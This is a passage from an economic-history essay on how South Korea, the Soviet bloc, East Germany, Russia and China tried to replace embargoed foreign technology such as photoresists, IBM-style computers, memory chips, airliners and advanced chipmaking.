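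Samsung and SK Hynix, the country's two big chipmakers, had also invested in Inpria, an American developer of EUV resist. Jang reports in *Japan Accelerates Semiconductor Process Market Share* that JSR then bought Inpria. But the South Korean firm Dongjin Semichem developed resists for the older deep ultraviolet machines, and its EUV resist passed Samsung's tests in December 2021, two and a half years after the restrictions began.

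Polyimide film caused the least trouble. A year after the restrictions began, Asia Economy reported that Japan still supplied more than 90% of imports, but South Korean companies had already made good progress toward making the film before the dispute. Makioka and Zhang found no noticeable change in trade, probably because the rule covered only some types.

The shortages did not clearly stop chip production. South Korea exported fewer chips in late 2019, but demand for memory chips was weak at the time. In August 2019 the government promised about 7.8 trillion won, or $6.5 billion, over seven years for research on materials, parts and equipment. That is over $900 million a year, more than the country had been spending on the three materials from Japan, though the plan covered about a hundred products. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023.

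### Why photoresist took longer

Hydrogen fluoride is a simple compound, so a new supplier knows exactly what it has to make. The difficulty is removing nearly all metals and particles, because a trace of either can ruin a circuit. Reaching that purity takes practice and expensive equipment, but a laboratory can measure how close a sample is.

A photoresist is a mixture of a polymer, light-sensitive chemicals and solvents that has to suit a particular lithography machine and often a particular layer of a chip. Even a pure sample may print a ragged line. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK), a leading Japanese producer, told the Taipei Times (2019) that a new resist takes up to two years to develop. A Citigroup analyst in the same article said of the Japanese firms' experience, "The accumulation is just too big for new players." Much of that experience is tacit knowledge the firms gained by adjusting formulas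 alongside chipmakers. They also hold many patents on EUV resists, so a newcomer must find a different formula or pay for a licence. With hydrogen fluoride, by contrast, firms can patent ways of purifying the chemical but not the chemical itself.

The customer then has to qualify the material, which means proving it works in mass production. Engineers use it on test wafers, check the patterns for defects, and test the finished chips. A wafer can spend about three months in a factory, so a fault may take that long to appear. TrendForce reports that qualifying South Korean substitutes takes years. Even a small change to the material can require new tests. In April 2026 Japanese resist makers ran short of two solvents because of the war in Iran, and considered buying them from South Korea or China. According to UDN's *日溶劑生產傳遇瓶頸 韓晶片產能恐受衝擊*, Samsung and SK Hynix would have had to requalify resists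 they already used if the solvents' source had changed.

Qualification also helps explain why South Korea had replaced so little of its Japanese supply before 2019. A chipmaker that tried a cheaper local resist could save a tiny fraction of its costs, but a bad batch could ruin wafers worth far more. Hirschman noticed a similar reluctance among Latin American manufacturers to buy from a new domestic supplier. Japan's restrictions made staying with the old supplier risky too, so chipmakers had more reason to try local firms.

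### A leading exporter's remaining suppliers

South Korea exported $56.4 billion of chips in October 2026, almost half of its exports that month, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026). Yet 53 years after the drive began, its chip industry still depends on foreign materials. Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era* describes a shift to domestic suppliers for ordinary materials but renewed dependence on Japan for the most advanced ones. As with Brazil's computers, the technology advanced while local firms were catching up.

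South Korea's chip industry also depends on suppliers outside Japan. After war broke out in Iran in 2026, chip companies warned that they might run short of helium, which comes partly from Qatar and has no good substitute. The industry ministry listed 14 other items that came largely from the Middle East. Evertiq's *South Korea flags risk to semiconductor materials amid Iran conflict* (2026) notes that many of these were available elsewhere, and SK Hynix said it had enough helium in stock. Chinese export controls caused a more immediate shortage. By December, according to 권 (2026), in *中 광물 수출 통제, 반도체 소부장 공급망 위기 현실*, companies that make lasers for chip factories could not get enough parts containing germanium, which was delaying production.

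South Korea's size as a customer gives foreign suppliers a reason to build plants there. TOK has had a photoresist subsidiary in the country since 2012, and in September 2026 it completed a second plant, for high-purity chemicals, at a cost of 101 billion won ($73 million), according to Cheng (2026), in *TOK completes KRW101 billion facility in South Korea*. TOK expects to start production there in the first half of 2027. Japan could not stop that plant's deliveries by refusing an export licence for the finished chemicals, but a Japanese company still owns the plant and knows how to run it.

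## Embargoed technology in the Soviet bloc and in Russia since 2022

The Soviet bloc faced a Western embargo on advanced technology for more than four decades, whereas Japan's restrictions on South Korea covered three materials and lasted less than four years. The United States and its allies coordinated the embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which operated in Paris from 1950 to 1994. Its members, eventually most of NATO plus Japan and Australia, agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, and each government enforced the lists under its own law. A company needed an exception to sell a listed product to the bloc, and any member could block that exception.

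Members periodically removed common products from the embargo list and added newer ones, so the bloc could often legally buy what the West no longer considered advanced. When the US government blocked the sale of a $13 million computer to the Soviet Union in the 1970s, Time reported that Western experts thought Soviet computing was three to ten years behind and not catching up. Bloc governments could wait for older machines to come off the list, smuggle newer ones, or build their own. They mostly built their own large computers, based on an American design.

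### Copying IBM

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that all ran the same programs, so a customer could move to a larger model without rewriting its software. Soviet design bureaus made several kinds of computer that could not run one another's programs. The most powerful, the BESM-6, was an original design from Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow, but factories built only about 350 in two decades. According to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), the BESM-6 convinced planners that Soviet technology could come close to the Western state of the art but not pass it.

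Lebedev's institute was the first to lead the project for a common family of computers. According to computer-museum.ru, the institute's 1966 report already listed points in favour of System/360. In 1967 the Soviet leadership adopted Resolution 1180/420, which made foreign computers part of its plan to expand production. In a University of Maryland thesis, Cappiello calls this choice the "Make-or-Take" decision, a term from the historian Anne Fitzpatrick. According to the CIA, the final decision to follow IBM's pattern came in 1969, when five East European countries joined the project, though work on some models must have begun earlier. The new family became known as Ryad, Russian for "series".

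The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* noted that the planners hoped copying would save time and money. They also hoped to get the programs that IBM's customers had already written. Any computer that obeys the same instructions as a System/360 can run its programs, and IBM published the instructions in its manuals, so engineers did not have to reproduce IBM's circuits. But the bloc still had to make its own circuits, disk drives and printers.

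The first Ryad computers went into production in 1972, five years after the resolution and eight after IBM's announcement. The CIA memorandum, written in the 1970s, described the programme as "in serious trouble", at least three years late and still several years from large-scale production. The planners had wanted 35,000 machines in operation by 1980, but factories made somewhat more than 15,000 over the entire programme, which ran into the 1990s.

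Critics have long blamed the decision for destroying better Soviet designs. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called it the greatest American victory of the Cold War. Bureaus that had developed their own computers did have to work on Ryad instead. But Lebedev and Bashir Rameev, another leading designer, had wanted to work with the British company ICL, whose computers were closely related to System/360. So when the Soviet Union turned ICL down, it lost an experienced teacher more than an original design.

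Lebedev's institute also continued to produce original designs, and later built the Elbrus computers for the armed forces. These contained many new ideas but arrived years late, largely because Soviet industry could not supply enough fast, reliable chips, a problem Ryad engineers also faced. Original designs might have made better use of poor components, but they would probably not have closed the gap with IBM.

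### Why a copy stays behind

IBM announced System/370, the successor to System/360, in 1970, before any Ryad computer had gone into production. The bloc's versions of System/370 followed between 1977 and 1979. Despite a decade of experience, the delay was still seven to nine years, compared with eight for the first generation.

Copying tends to keep the copier a fixed time behind the leader, because the copier cannot start until the original exists. Suppose the leader brings out a new design every six years and a copy takes seven years to reach production. Each copy is then based on a design that is seven years old when the copy first appears and thirteen years old when the next copy replaces it. Building more factories increases the number of machines but does not shorten the delay. The copier can shorten it only by copying faster or by designing its own machines, so that it can start work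 before the leader's product comes out.

The Soviet bloc could not easily do that, because it had chosen IBM's design in order to run IBM's programs. If its engineers had guessed IBM's next set of instructions wrongly, their machines could not have run IBM's next programs. They also knew what IBM had decided but not what it had tried and rejected, much as the Putilovets engineers could take a Fordson tractor apart without learning what its parts were made of.

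Such a lag is very expensive in memory chips because they improve so quickly. When prices halve every eighteen months, a producer seven and a half years behind pays 32 times as much as the leader for the same amount of memory.

### East Germany's one-megabit chip

In 1977 a report warned East Germany's ruling party that the country was up to nine years behind the leaders in microelectronics (Marotz, 2021, *GDR 1 megabit memory chip*). The lag threatened one of the country's main exports, machinery, because customers increasingly expected electronic controls. The government responded with a large research programme and industrial espionage.

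East Germany damaged its best research group. Dolores Augustine recounts in *Red Prometheus* (2007) that Werner Hartmann, the physicist who founded microelectronics research in Dresden, lost his post in 1974 after years of investigation by the Stasi, the secret police. She portrays East German engineers as capable but hampered by secrecy and political control.

The programme's early copies lagged less than the Ryad computers had. East German engineers had a version of the American Z80 processor in 1980, four years after the original, and one of the Z8000 in 1984, five years after. In 1986 the government asked the Dresden centre and the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena for a one-megabit memory chip, which holds about a million binary digits. They presented one to the country's leader, Erich Honecker, on 12 September 1988. According to the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C*,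 some of the staff had secretly swapped the chip for a similar part before the presentation, and one of them still has the original.

East Germany presented its chip only about two years after Japanese companies had begun mass production, but it had made only samples. Later accounts put the Dresden centre's total output in the tens of thousands and its yield at about a fifth, while Toshiba alone was making more than a million chips a month. East Germany had too few customers to gain the production experience it needed to make the chip cheaply.

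Marotz estimated that the chip would have cost about 100 times as much as its Western counterpart. The ratio was similar for the simpler 256-kilobit chip, which cost about 534 East German marks to make, compared with a world price of four or five West German marks. Comparing the two currencies one for one exaggerates the waste, though, because in the late 1980s East Germany used about 4.40 of its own marks to earn one West German mark from exports. It could therefore have paid for an imported 256-kilobit chip by exporting about 20 East German marks' worth of other goods. Making the chip at home used roughly 27 times the resources needed to import it, before counting the foreign currency spent on equipment. Few measured examples of import substitution have a higher domestic resource cost.

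East Germany's microelectronics programme took about 7% of the country's industrial investment between 1986 and 1990, according to *Kombinat Mikroelektronik Erfurt*. By a widely cited estimate, the country spent 14 billion marks on investment in the later 1980s, a similar sum on research, and about 4 billion West German marks on imports. In October 1989 the head of state planning, Gerhard Schürer, reported that the government was spending over 3 billion marks a year to cover the difference between what microelectronics cost and what buyers paid. The country was then struggling to pay its foreign debts.

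CoCom barred the sale of the machines the programme needed, so the Stasi and a secretive foreign trade organisation bought many of them through front companies. The middlemen charged a premium, and the buyers could not ask the manufacturer to install or repair a smuggled machine. *Seduced by Secrets* (Kristie Macrakis, 2008) describes how Toshiba also secretly sold East Germany know-how for its 256-kilobit chip. In 1987 Toshiba got into serious trouble in Washington because a subsidiary had broken CoCom rules by selling the Soviet Union milling machines for submarine propellers. Toshiba then wanted the evidence of its East German deal destroyed, and East German officials destroyed a set of documents but kept copies.

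Olaf Klenke, in *Ist die DDR an der Globalisierung gescheitert?* (2001), describes how East Germany pursued its chip programme while chipmaking was becoming ever more international. Siemens, a leading West German company, was much richer than the Dresden centre and could buy any equipment it liked, but in 1985 it licensed Toshiba's one-megabit design because it judged that relying on its own would be too slow. East Germany, with about 16 million people, was trying to develop such a chip alone.

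The programme did leave skills behind. *Made in GDR* (Park, 2019) traces the success of "Silicon Saxony", a cluster of hundreds of technology firms around Dresden, to the leadership's 1986 decision. Siemens and the American company AMD built large chip factories there in the 1990s and hired many local engineers. The factories used foreign machines and designs and received generous subsidies, so East German skills became valuable once the country had stopped trying to replace foreign suppliers.

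### Russian airliners without Western parts

Russia faced a new embargo after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. CoCom no longer existed, and Russia was a member of its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, so Western governments coordinated their restrictions separately. They stopped supplies of aircraft, spare parts and advanced chips within weeks. Russian airlines relied on Boeing and Airbus planes to carry most of their passenger traffic.

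The country's intended replacement, the MC-21, was already late. Its designers presented it in 2005 and expected it to enter service in 2012, according to 76.ru's *У нас есть Boeing дома* (2026). Like Brazil's Embraer, they planned to buy some of the hardest parts abroad. The version with American engines received its Russian certificate at the end of 2021, and Fortune's *War is latest setback for Russia's answer to the Boeing 737 Max* (2022) reported that deliveries were due to begin in 2022.

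Sanctions then forced the manufacturer to replace the MC-21's foreign engines, wing materials and many other components (Roslyakov, *Russia Is Betting on the MC-21 to Reverse Its Aviation Decline*, 2026). Russia had a suitable engine, the PD-14, only because it had started work on it about fourteen years earlier. By October 2025 only five of the aircraft's more than 200 systems still had to be replaced, making it about 97% Russian by count (Interfax, *MC-21 certification expected at end of 2026*, 2025). But those five included the weather radar, the anti-icing system and the power supply, which an airliner cannot do without.

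The other main project was the Superjet, a 100-seat airliner that Russia had built with foreign partners since the 2000s. Its new version, the SJ-100, has Russian engines and systems. Lenta.ru's *Поставки импортозамещенного самолета SJ-100 перенесли* (2026) reports that in 2022 the government planned to start delivering it in 2023 and to make 20 a year from 2024. Deliveries of both aircraft have slipped to 2027.

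| | MC-21 | Superjet |
|---|---|---|
| First deliveries, as promised in 2022 | 2024 | 2023 |
| First deliveries, as promised in late 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Certification tests completed by 8 October 2026 | 115 of 301 | 233 of 294 |
| Delivered to airlines with Russian parts | none | none |

Dengi.ua's *Import Substitution Collapses* reports the 2024 promise for the MC-21, and Kommersant's *Sukhoi Superjet-100 завершил почти 80% летных испытаний* (2026) gives the Russian aviation regulator's test counts. On 17 November the industry ministry repeated that regular deliveries would begin in 2027, according to TASS's *Regular supplies of domestically produced mainline aircraft scheduled to begin in 2027* (2026).

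Manufacturers have given more optimistic figures than the regulator. On 11 November Rostec, the state corporation that owns the MC-21's manufacturer, announced that the aircraft had made more than 60% of its certification flights (Kommersant, *Самолет МС-21 выполнил более 60% полетов по программе сертификации*, 2026). Five weeks earlier the regulator had counted 38% of the tests as complete. Making up the difference in that time would have taken at least 66 tests, but the four test aircraft had made only 28 flights in all of September, so Rostec was almost certainly counting something else. Rostec's head, Sergei Chemezov, said in May that the Superjet had completed 80% of its certification flights, while the regulator's count in October was 79%.

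The number of test flights is also a poor measure of how much work remains. According to 360.ru's *«Аэрофлот» ждет первые МС-21 в 2027 году* (2026), only one of the four MC-21 test aircraft had entirely Russian engines and systems. Andrei Patrakov, an aviation expert who used to work on the programme, told the outlet that tests with foreign engines cannot count towards the Russian-engined version. He also said that the last few requirements can take more flying than all the earlier ones together. A certificate may also come with restrictions. In June 2026 Russia's new turboprop, the Il-114-300, received permission to fly only between −9 and +25°C, a serious limitation in Russia.

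### Heavier, dearer and fewer

Russian parts made the MC-21 about six tonnes heavier, which reduced its range. Its designers originally wanted 6,350 km and later promised 5,100 km with Russian engines. The manufacturer now gives 3,830 km with 175 passengers, according to Interfax's *Дальность полета "укороченного" МС-21 превысит 5 тысяч километров*. An Airbus A320neo can fly 6,300 km. The MC-21's chief designer told President Putin in June 2026 that the plane can fly 2,950 km with a full load of passengers and cargo, Vesti reported. That is roughly the distance from Moscow to Novosibirsk and less than half the distance to Vladivostok.

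Defenders of the MC-21 reply that most flights are within its range. VPK.name's *Самолет МС-21 дал новый повод для гордости* reports that the present range covers up to 90% of domestic routes, and that engineers had at one point expected only 2,300 km. The aviation editor Roman Gusarov adds that the first Boeing 737s flew only 2,500 km and took decades to improve. This is a fair defence of the MC-21 as a domestic airliner, but to sell abroad it has to compete with today's Boeings. The government has already ordered a shortened version to recover some range, at a development cost of 19.7 billion rubles. The manufacturer's claims about fuel use are harder to judge. Centrum.cz's *Rusko chce s MC-21 vyzrát na Airbus i Boeing* (2026) points out that no airline flies the aircraft and no outsider has checked the claims.

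The price of the first 18 MC-21s rose from 58.3 billion rubles in 2023 to 96.1 billion, or about 5.3 billion each. 76.ru estimates that this is near the top of what airlines actually pay for a new Boeing 737-10, which can fly 50% farther. Russia will therefore charge roughly the world price for a less capable aircraft, and that price excludes most of what the state has spent. RIA Novosti's *Инвестиции в проект МС-21 превысят 65 миллиардов рублей* (2026) gives an official investment figure of 65.8 billion rubles for 2019 to 2027, but this covers only the production project at the Irkutsk plant. In July 2026 Putin allotted another 200 billion rubles to the aircraft industry to keep its factories busy until the end of the year, according to Kommersant.

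Russia has scaled back its wider plan to build airliners. In 2022 the government promised 1,036 by 2030. None of these had reached an airline by July 2026, Svobodnaya Pressa reported, and Soha's *Kế hoạch sản xuất 1.000 máy bay nội địa của Nga* repeated this at the end of October. *План масштабного производства российских самолетов сократили и отложили на 2035 год* (2026), from the opposition site Charter97, reports that airlines and the state did receive 13 new aircraft between 2022 and 2025. Twelve were Superjets of the older type with foreign parts, and the other was a Tu-214 that carries a deputy prime minister. The article also reports a revised plan for about 570 aircraft by 2035. The plan needs 3 trillion rubles, nearly three-quarters of the liquid assets in Russia's national wealth fund.

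Even that may be too many, since Soha cites an estimate of 150 to 200 aircraft by 2031, about 50 of them MC-21s. Final assembly is only one constraint. The Il-114 plant depends on some 15,000 suppliers that have never had to expand together, and a new line can at best double its output each year. The MC-21's annual production target for 2030 has fallen from 72 to 36, or three a month. By comparison, Airbus aimed for 60 A320-family aircraft a month within four years of delivering the first A320neo.

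Russia has managed without new foreign airliners mainly by wearing out the ones it had, which sanctions were meant to ground. Aeroflot, the largest Russian airline, expects to keep its Boeing and Airbus narrowbodies until 2030–35, ch-aviation reports. Roslyakov describes improvised supply chains for their spare parts. Interfax reports that about 160 older Superjets still fly with Franco-Russian engines, and that the regulator has extended the engines' permitted life so that they can continue until 2028 or 2029.

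### Chip machines thirty years behind

Russia is further from self-sufficiency in chips than in aircraft. Before 2022 Russian companies designed processors such as Baikal and Elbrus, which descends from a Soviet computer family, but the Taiwanese company TSMC made the advanced ones. TSMC stopped after the invasion. Russia's largest chipmaker, Mikron, can make features as small as 90 nanometres, which the industry's leaders achieved around 2003. Mikron depends on imported machines and on technology licensed from the European company STMicroelectronics.

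Official plans called for a Russian lithography machine that could print features of 350 nanometres by 2024 and one for 130 nanometres by 2026. The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center, working with the Belarusian company Planar, announced in March 2025 that it had finished the 350-nanometre machine. Leading chipmakers used a 350-nanometre process in about 1995, and it is still useful for power electronics and some military equipment. Making any lithography machine is an achievement, but finishing one doesn't show that factories can buy it in quantity or run it reliably.

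The government set much bolder targets for the chips themselves, with 28-nanometre production by 2027 and 14-nanometre by 2030. Chipmakers normally print 28-nanometre chips with immersion machines, which pass deep ultraviolet light through water, and no Russian company makes one. To meet the 28-nanometre target with its own equipment, Russia would have to make in about three years the progress that took the world's leading toolmakers about fifteen.

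In 2025 a physics institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences proposed a different route, leading to advanced EUV machines by 2036. They would use light with a wavelength of 11.2 nanometres instead of the 13.5 that existing EUV machines use. This could avoid the delay that comes with copying, and the institute expects the machines to be simpler and cheaper. But a different wavelength needs its own mirrors and photoresists, so Russia could not use the ones that foreign firms spent decades developing.

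### From Western suppliers to Chinese ones

For many other goods, Russia switched to new foreign suppliers instead of making the goods itself. Chinese brands had less than a tenth of Russia's new car market in 2021 and more than half by the end of 2023. At the end of 2022, a former Renault factory in Moscow began assembling cars under the revived Soviet brand Moskvich, using kits from the Chinese carmaker JAC. A count of cars leaving Russian factories would show this as a recovery of domestic industry, although Russian workers were doing only the last and easiest stage of production.

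China became even more important for military inputs. Nathaniel Sher of the Carnegie Endowment estimated in 2024 that China supplied about 90% of Russia's imports of the goods that Western governments most wanted to keep from its arms industry, such as chips and machine tools. Before the war, China's share was about a third. Some of these goods were Western products that reached Russia through Chinese and Hong Kong traders, so the 90% figure overstates how far Chinese manufacturers had replaced Western ones.

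Switching suppliers was much faster than building factories, but it was expensive. Economists at the Bank of Finland calculated that Chinese exporters raised their prices for export-controlled goods by an average of 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for other customers. The sellers knew that Russia had few alternatives. Selling to Russia also became riskier in December 2023, when the United States threatened to punish foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Many Chinese banks began to delay or refuse Russian payments, and Chinese exports to Russia fell the following spring.

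Russia could not simply buy airliners from China. A Russian aviation official said in March 2022 that Chinese suppliers had refused to provide aircraft parts, and China's own new airliner, the C919, uses Franco-American engines that the US government can withhold. Nor could Russia rely on China for advanced chipmaking machines, which China is also short of. Russia has therefore had to attempt real self-sufficiency in products for which China also depends on the West.

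## China's chip factories: money spent and dependence left

China is in a far stronger position than Russia. Its factories assemble so many of the world's phones and computers that about 35% of all chip shipments went there in 2019, according to *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), a report by the consulting firm BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies. China therefore had the customers that East Germany's chipmakers lacked, but most of those customers preferred to buy abroad.

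### Twelve years of public money

In 2014 the Chinese government set up a national fund to invest in chip companies. Because the fund buys shares rather than giving subsidies, the state may get its money back. The finance ministry, state banks and state-owned companies have provided most of the capital, in three phases.

| Phase | Year | Capital, billion yuan | Approximate value at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
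| First | 2014 | 139 | $22 billion |
| Second | 2019 | 204 | $29 billion |
| Third | 2024 | 344 | $47.5 billion |

The three phases add up to nearly $100 billion, but BCG and SIA estimated that a single advanced factory for processors or memory costs $30 to 40 billion to build and run for ten years. Even the third phase would pay for little more than one. The planners expected the fund to attract other investors, and local governments have added cheap land, loans, tax breaks and share purchases.

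Nobody has a reliable total for this support. SIA has put it at more than $150 billion between 2014 and 2030, while DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026) refers to hundreds of billions of dollars already spent. The total depends largely on whether one counts a share purchase in full or only the part the state is unlikely to recover. In January 2026 the Russian outlet CNews cited a newspaper report that officials were preparing another package of up to 500 billion yuan, or about $72 billion.

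Chips were also a priority of Made in China 2025, a ten-year industrial plan from 2015. In most accounts, this plan set the goal of meeting 70% of China's chip demand from domestic production by 2025, but *Where has China's push for chip self-reliance taken it?* (Li, 2026) attributes the goal to the five-year plan that began in 2021.

The plan alarmed the United States, which in 2019 barred American companies from supplying the telecoms and chip design company Huawei without a licence. The Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped ASML from shipping EUV machines to China. In 2020 the United States extended the Huawei ban to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so Huawei lost TSMC, its main chip manufacturer. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to all of China, and barred Americans from helping Chinese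 factories make advanced chips.

China responded by raising its ambitions. Li reports that the proposal for the 2026–2030 plan calls for "extraordinary" measures across the supply chain, including high-end equipment.

### Factories that never made a chip

Local governments competed to have their own chip factories, and some backed people who could not build one. The founders of Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor, who had no track record in chipmaking, announced a 128-billion-yuan factory in 2017. They hired a former head of research at TSMC and held a ceremony when a lithography machine arrived from ASML, then used the machine as collateral for a bank loan. The local government took over when the money ran out, and in early 2021 the company dismissed its staff without having made a chip. The Wall Street Journal counted at least six large failures in three years, which cost at least $2.3 billion.

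The national fund had troubles too. In July 2022 China's anti-corruption agency began investigating its head, Ding Wenwu, and several executives of the company that managed its investments. Investigators also detained Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a technology group that had bought chip companies with borrowed money and defaulted on its bonds in 2020. In 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence for embezzlement and other crimes. Unigroup was badly run, but some of the money that passed through it helped found Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), now China's leading maker of flash memory.

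The failed factories cost little compared with what the state has spent on those that opened. Idle capacity may have cost more than the failures. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, was using only 68% of its capacity in early 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*.

### How self-sufficient is China in chips?

China fell far short of the 70% target, but the size of the gap depends on what one counts. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Targets 80% Chip Self-Sufficiency by 2030* (2026) cites a figure of 33% for 2024 from the newspaper Nikkei. Li reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated 14% for the same year and forecast a rise to 37% by 2030. Older figures from the research firm IC Insights help explain the difference.

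| What the figure counts | Year | Share of China's demand |
|---|---|---|
| Output of all chip plants in China, by value (IC Insights) | 2021 | 17% |
| Output of Chinese-owned companies in China, by value (IC Insights) | 2021 | 7% |
| Sales by domestic suppliers, by value (Goldman Sachs) | 2024 | 14% |
| Supply from Chinese companies (Nikkei) | 2024 | 33% |
| Supply of wafers for 7-nanometre and more advanced chips (Goldman Sachs) | 2025 | 8% |

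Foreign ownership accounts for the gap between the first two rows. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC all have large plants in China. The plants provide jobs and output, but their owners decide what to make there and need American permission to install many new machines.

Measuring self-sufficiency by the number of chips rather than their value can make an even bigger difference. Suppose a country uses 90 simple chips at $1 each and 10 advanced ones at $50. If it makes 60 of the simple chips, it is 60% self-sufficient by number but only 10% by value. Nikkei's figure would be easier to reconcile with Goldman's if it were closer to a unit count. The industry ministry also reports units, so its figure of 484 billion chips for 2025, up 85% in five years, is a poor measure of dependence. Analysts must also decide whether demand includes the many chips that Chinese factories put into phones for export.

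Thirteen industry executives proposed the new goal of 80% self-sufficiency by 2030, which is not an official target. According to Chinascope's *China Targets Raising Semiconductor Self-Sufficiency to 80 Percent*, they include leaders of SMIC, YMTC and the toolmaker NAURA, whose companies would receive much of the spending. They also want a test production line that uses only Chinese equipment to make 7-nanometre chips, which SMIC already makes on foreign machines.

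China has done best with older kinds of chip, which cars, appliances and industrial machines use in large numbers. Chinese companies hold about 30% of the world market for these chips, according to an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group cited by DW. China's share of world capacity could reach 42% by 2028, according to the industry body SEMI. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, notes that Chinese contract chipmakers can now fill their factories for these chips, raise prices and make money. Older chips change slowly enough for a latecomer to catch up.

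### Making advanced chips without EUV

SMIC makes its most advanced chips with immersion DUV machines, which cannot print the finest patterns in one go. The smallest distance between the centres of neighbouring lines, called the pitch, depends on the wavelength of the light and on the lens's numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light it can focus:

smallest pitch = wavelength ÷ (2 × numerical aperture)

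The best immersion machines use a 193-nanometre wavelength and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, which gives a theoretical limit of about 71 nanometres. Cnews.cz's *Čínská čipová technologie sílí* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis measured metal lines only 32.5 nanometres apart in SMIC's latest process, N+3. Names such as "7-nanometre" are labels for generations of technology and no longer match the size of anything on the chip.

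SMIC gets below the limit by splitting one pattern into several coarser ones. It prints some of the lines with one mask, then returns the wafer to the machine and prints others in the gaps. Two passes would bring the pitch down to 36 nanometres at best, which is still too coarse. According to Cnews.cz, SMIC probably needs at least four. Chipmakers can also print one set of lines and build thin films along their sides to create more. This takes fewer exposures but more coating and etching steps.

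Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a risk of misplacing a line. Suppose a chip has ten very fine layers and each exposure leaves 99% of the chips undamaged. About 90% of the chips work with one exposure per layer, but only 67% work with four, and those layers take four times as long to print.

SMIC's actual yields seem to be much worse. Goldman Sachs puts SMIC's yield on advanced chips at 23% in 2026 and expects 50% in 2030 and 75% in 2035 (Financial News, *China's 10-Year Semiconductor Self-Reliance Battle*, 2026). TSMC's yield can exceed 90%, depending on the chip's design and size (Observatorio Global UDLAP, *China's advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks*). If a wafer cost both companies the same, SMIC would spend about four times as much on each working chip. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50% more than TSMC for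 comparable products. Where customers pay by the wafer, they also bear the cost of the faulty chips.

The results are useful but dated. N+3 packs in transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6 process, which entered mass production around 2020, but Shilov (2026), in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, finds that it falls short of modern processes in speed and efficiency. Huawei used it for the Kirin 9030 Pro, a phone processor that it launched in late 2025. SemiAnalysis compared its performance to that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone, according to Kwang and Lee, in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*

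SMIC may not be able to take repeated exposure much further. Experts interviewed for *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) said that going beyond 5-nanometre-class chips is unlikely to be worth the cost. Practice can raise the yield of a given process, but every finer pattern needs more passes.

SMIC got some of its skills from its rivals. Its co-chief executive, Liang Mong-song, had been a senior engineer at TSMC and then Samsung. According to *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, a Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA, he has since guided SMIC's Beijing plants in copying the methods the company developed in Shanghai.

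### Memory

China is closer to the frontier in flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, than in processors. Flash makers increase capacity mainly by stacking more layers of memory cells, so they depend less on fine lithography and more on etching deep, even holes. In 2022 the analysis firm TechInsights found a YMTC chip with 232 layers, one of the most advanced then on sale. The United States blacklisted YMTC that December. American suppliers withdrew their engineers, but the company went on to produce newer generations of chips.

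ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) makes DRAM, the working memory of computers. The leading DRAM companies now use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to make their chips. CXMT started with designs from Qimonda, a bankrupt German company, and hired engineers from Taiwan and South Korea. It can now process about 300,000 wafers a month. Goldman Sachs expects it to meet about half of China's DRAM demand by 2028, but still places it two to three generations behind Samsung and SK Hynix.

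CXMT's revenue reached 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, seven times that of a year earlier, according to results reported in the state newspaper Global Times. This was more than five times SMIC's revenue. CXMT's chief executive credited higher output, better yields and a worldwide shortage that had pushed up prices. The shortage also inflates the value of China's chip exports, which more than doubled in the first ten months of 2026. Those exports include memory from Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China.

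The shortage matters most in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Li reports that CXMT planned to begin mass-producing HBM3 in the first half of 2026, by which time SK Hynix had already moved on to the next generation, HBM4. China could therefore make more AI processors and still lack the memory they need.

### Huawei, Nvidia and the shortage of advanced wafers

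Chinese companies have quickly taken over much of the domestic market for AI chips. *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan) gives figures from the research firm IDC for data-centre chips in the first half of 2026.

| Supplier | Chips shipped in China | Market share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | – | 7% |
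| Cambricon | – | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | – | 4% |
| Hygon | – | 3% |

Bernstein Research put Nvidia's share at 66% and Huawei's at 23% in 2024. Bernstein and IDC may count differently, but Nvidia's decline is clear, since its shipments fell by 44% in a year. The decline was smaller than Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, claimed in October 2025. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia's China market share fallen to zero* quotes him as saying the share had dropped from 95% to zero. IDC did not specify which Nvidia chips it counted or whether they included smuggled ones.

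Counting units overstates China's independence here too, because Nvidia's best chips are more powerful and cost more. The five Chinese companies in the table supplied 47% of the chips. A Chinese think tank cited by Global Times estimated that China accounted for 6% of world supply and 20 to 30% of world demand by value. On those figures, Chinese companies would meet only a fifth to a third of the country's demand even if they exported nothing. Chinese factories did not make all of Huawei's earlier chips, either. In 2025 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that Huawei had used front companies to obtain more than two million AI chip dies from TSMC.

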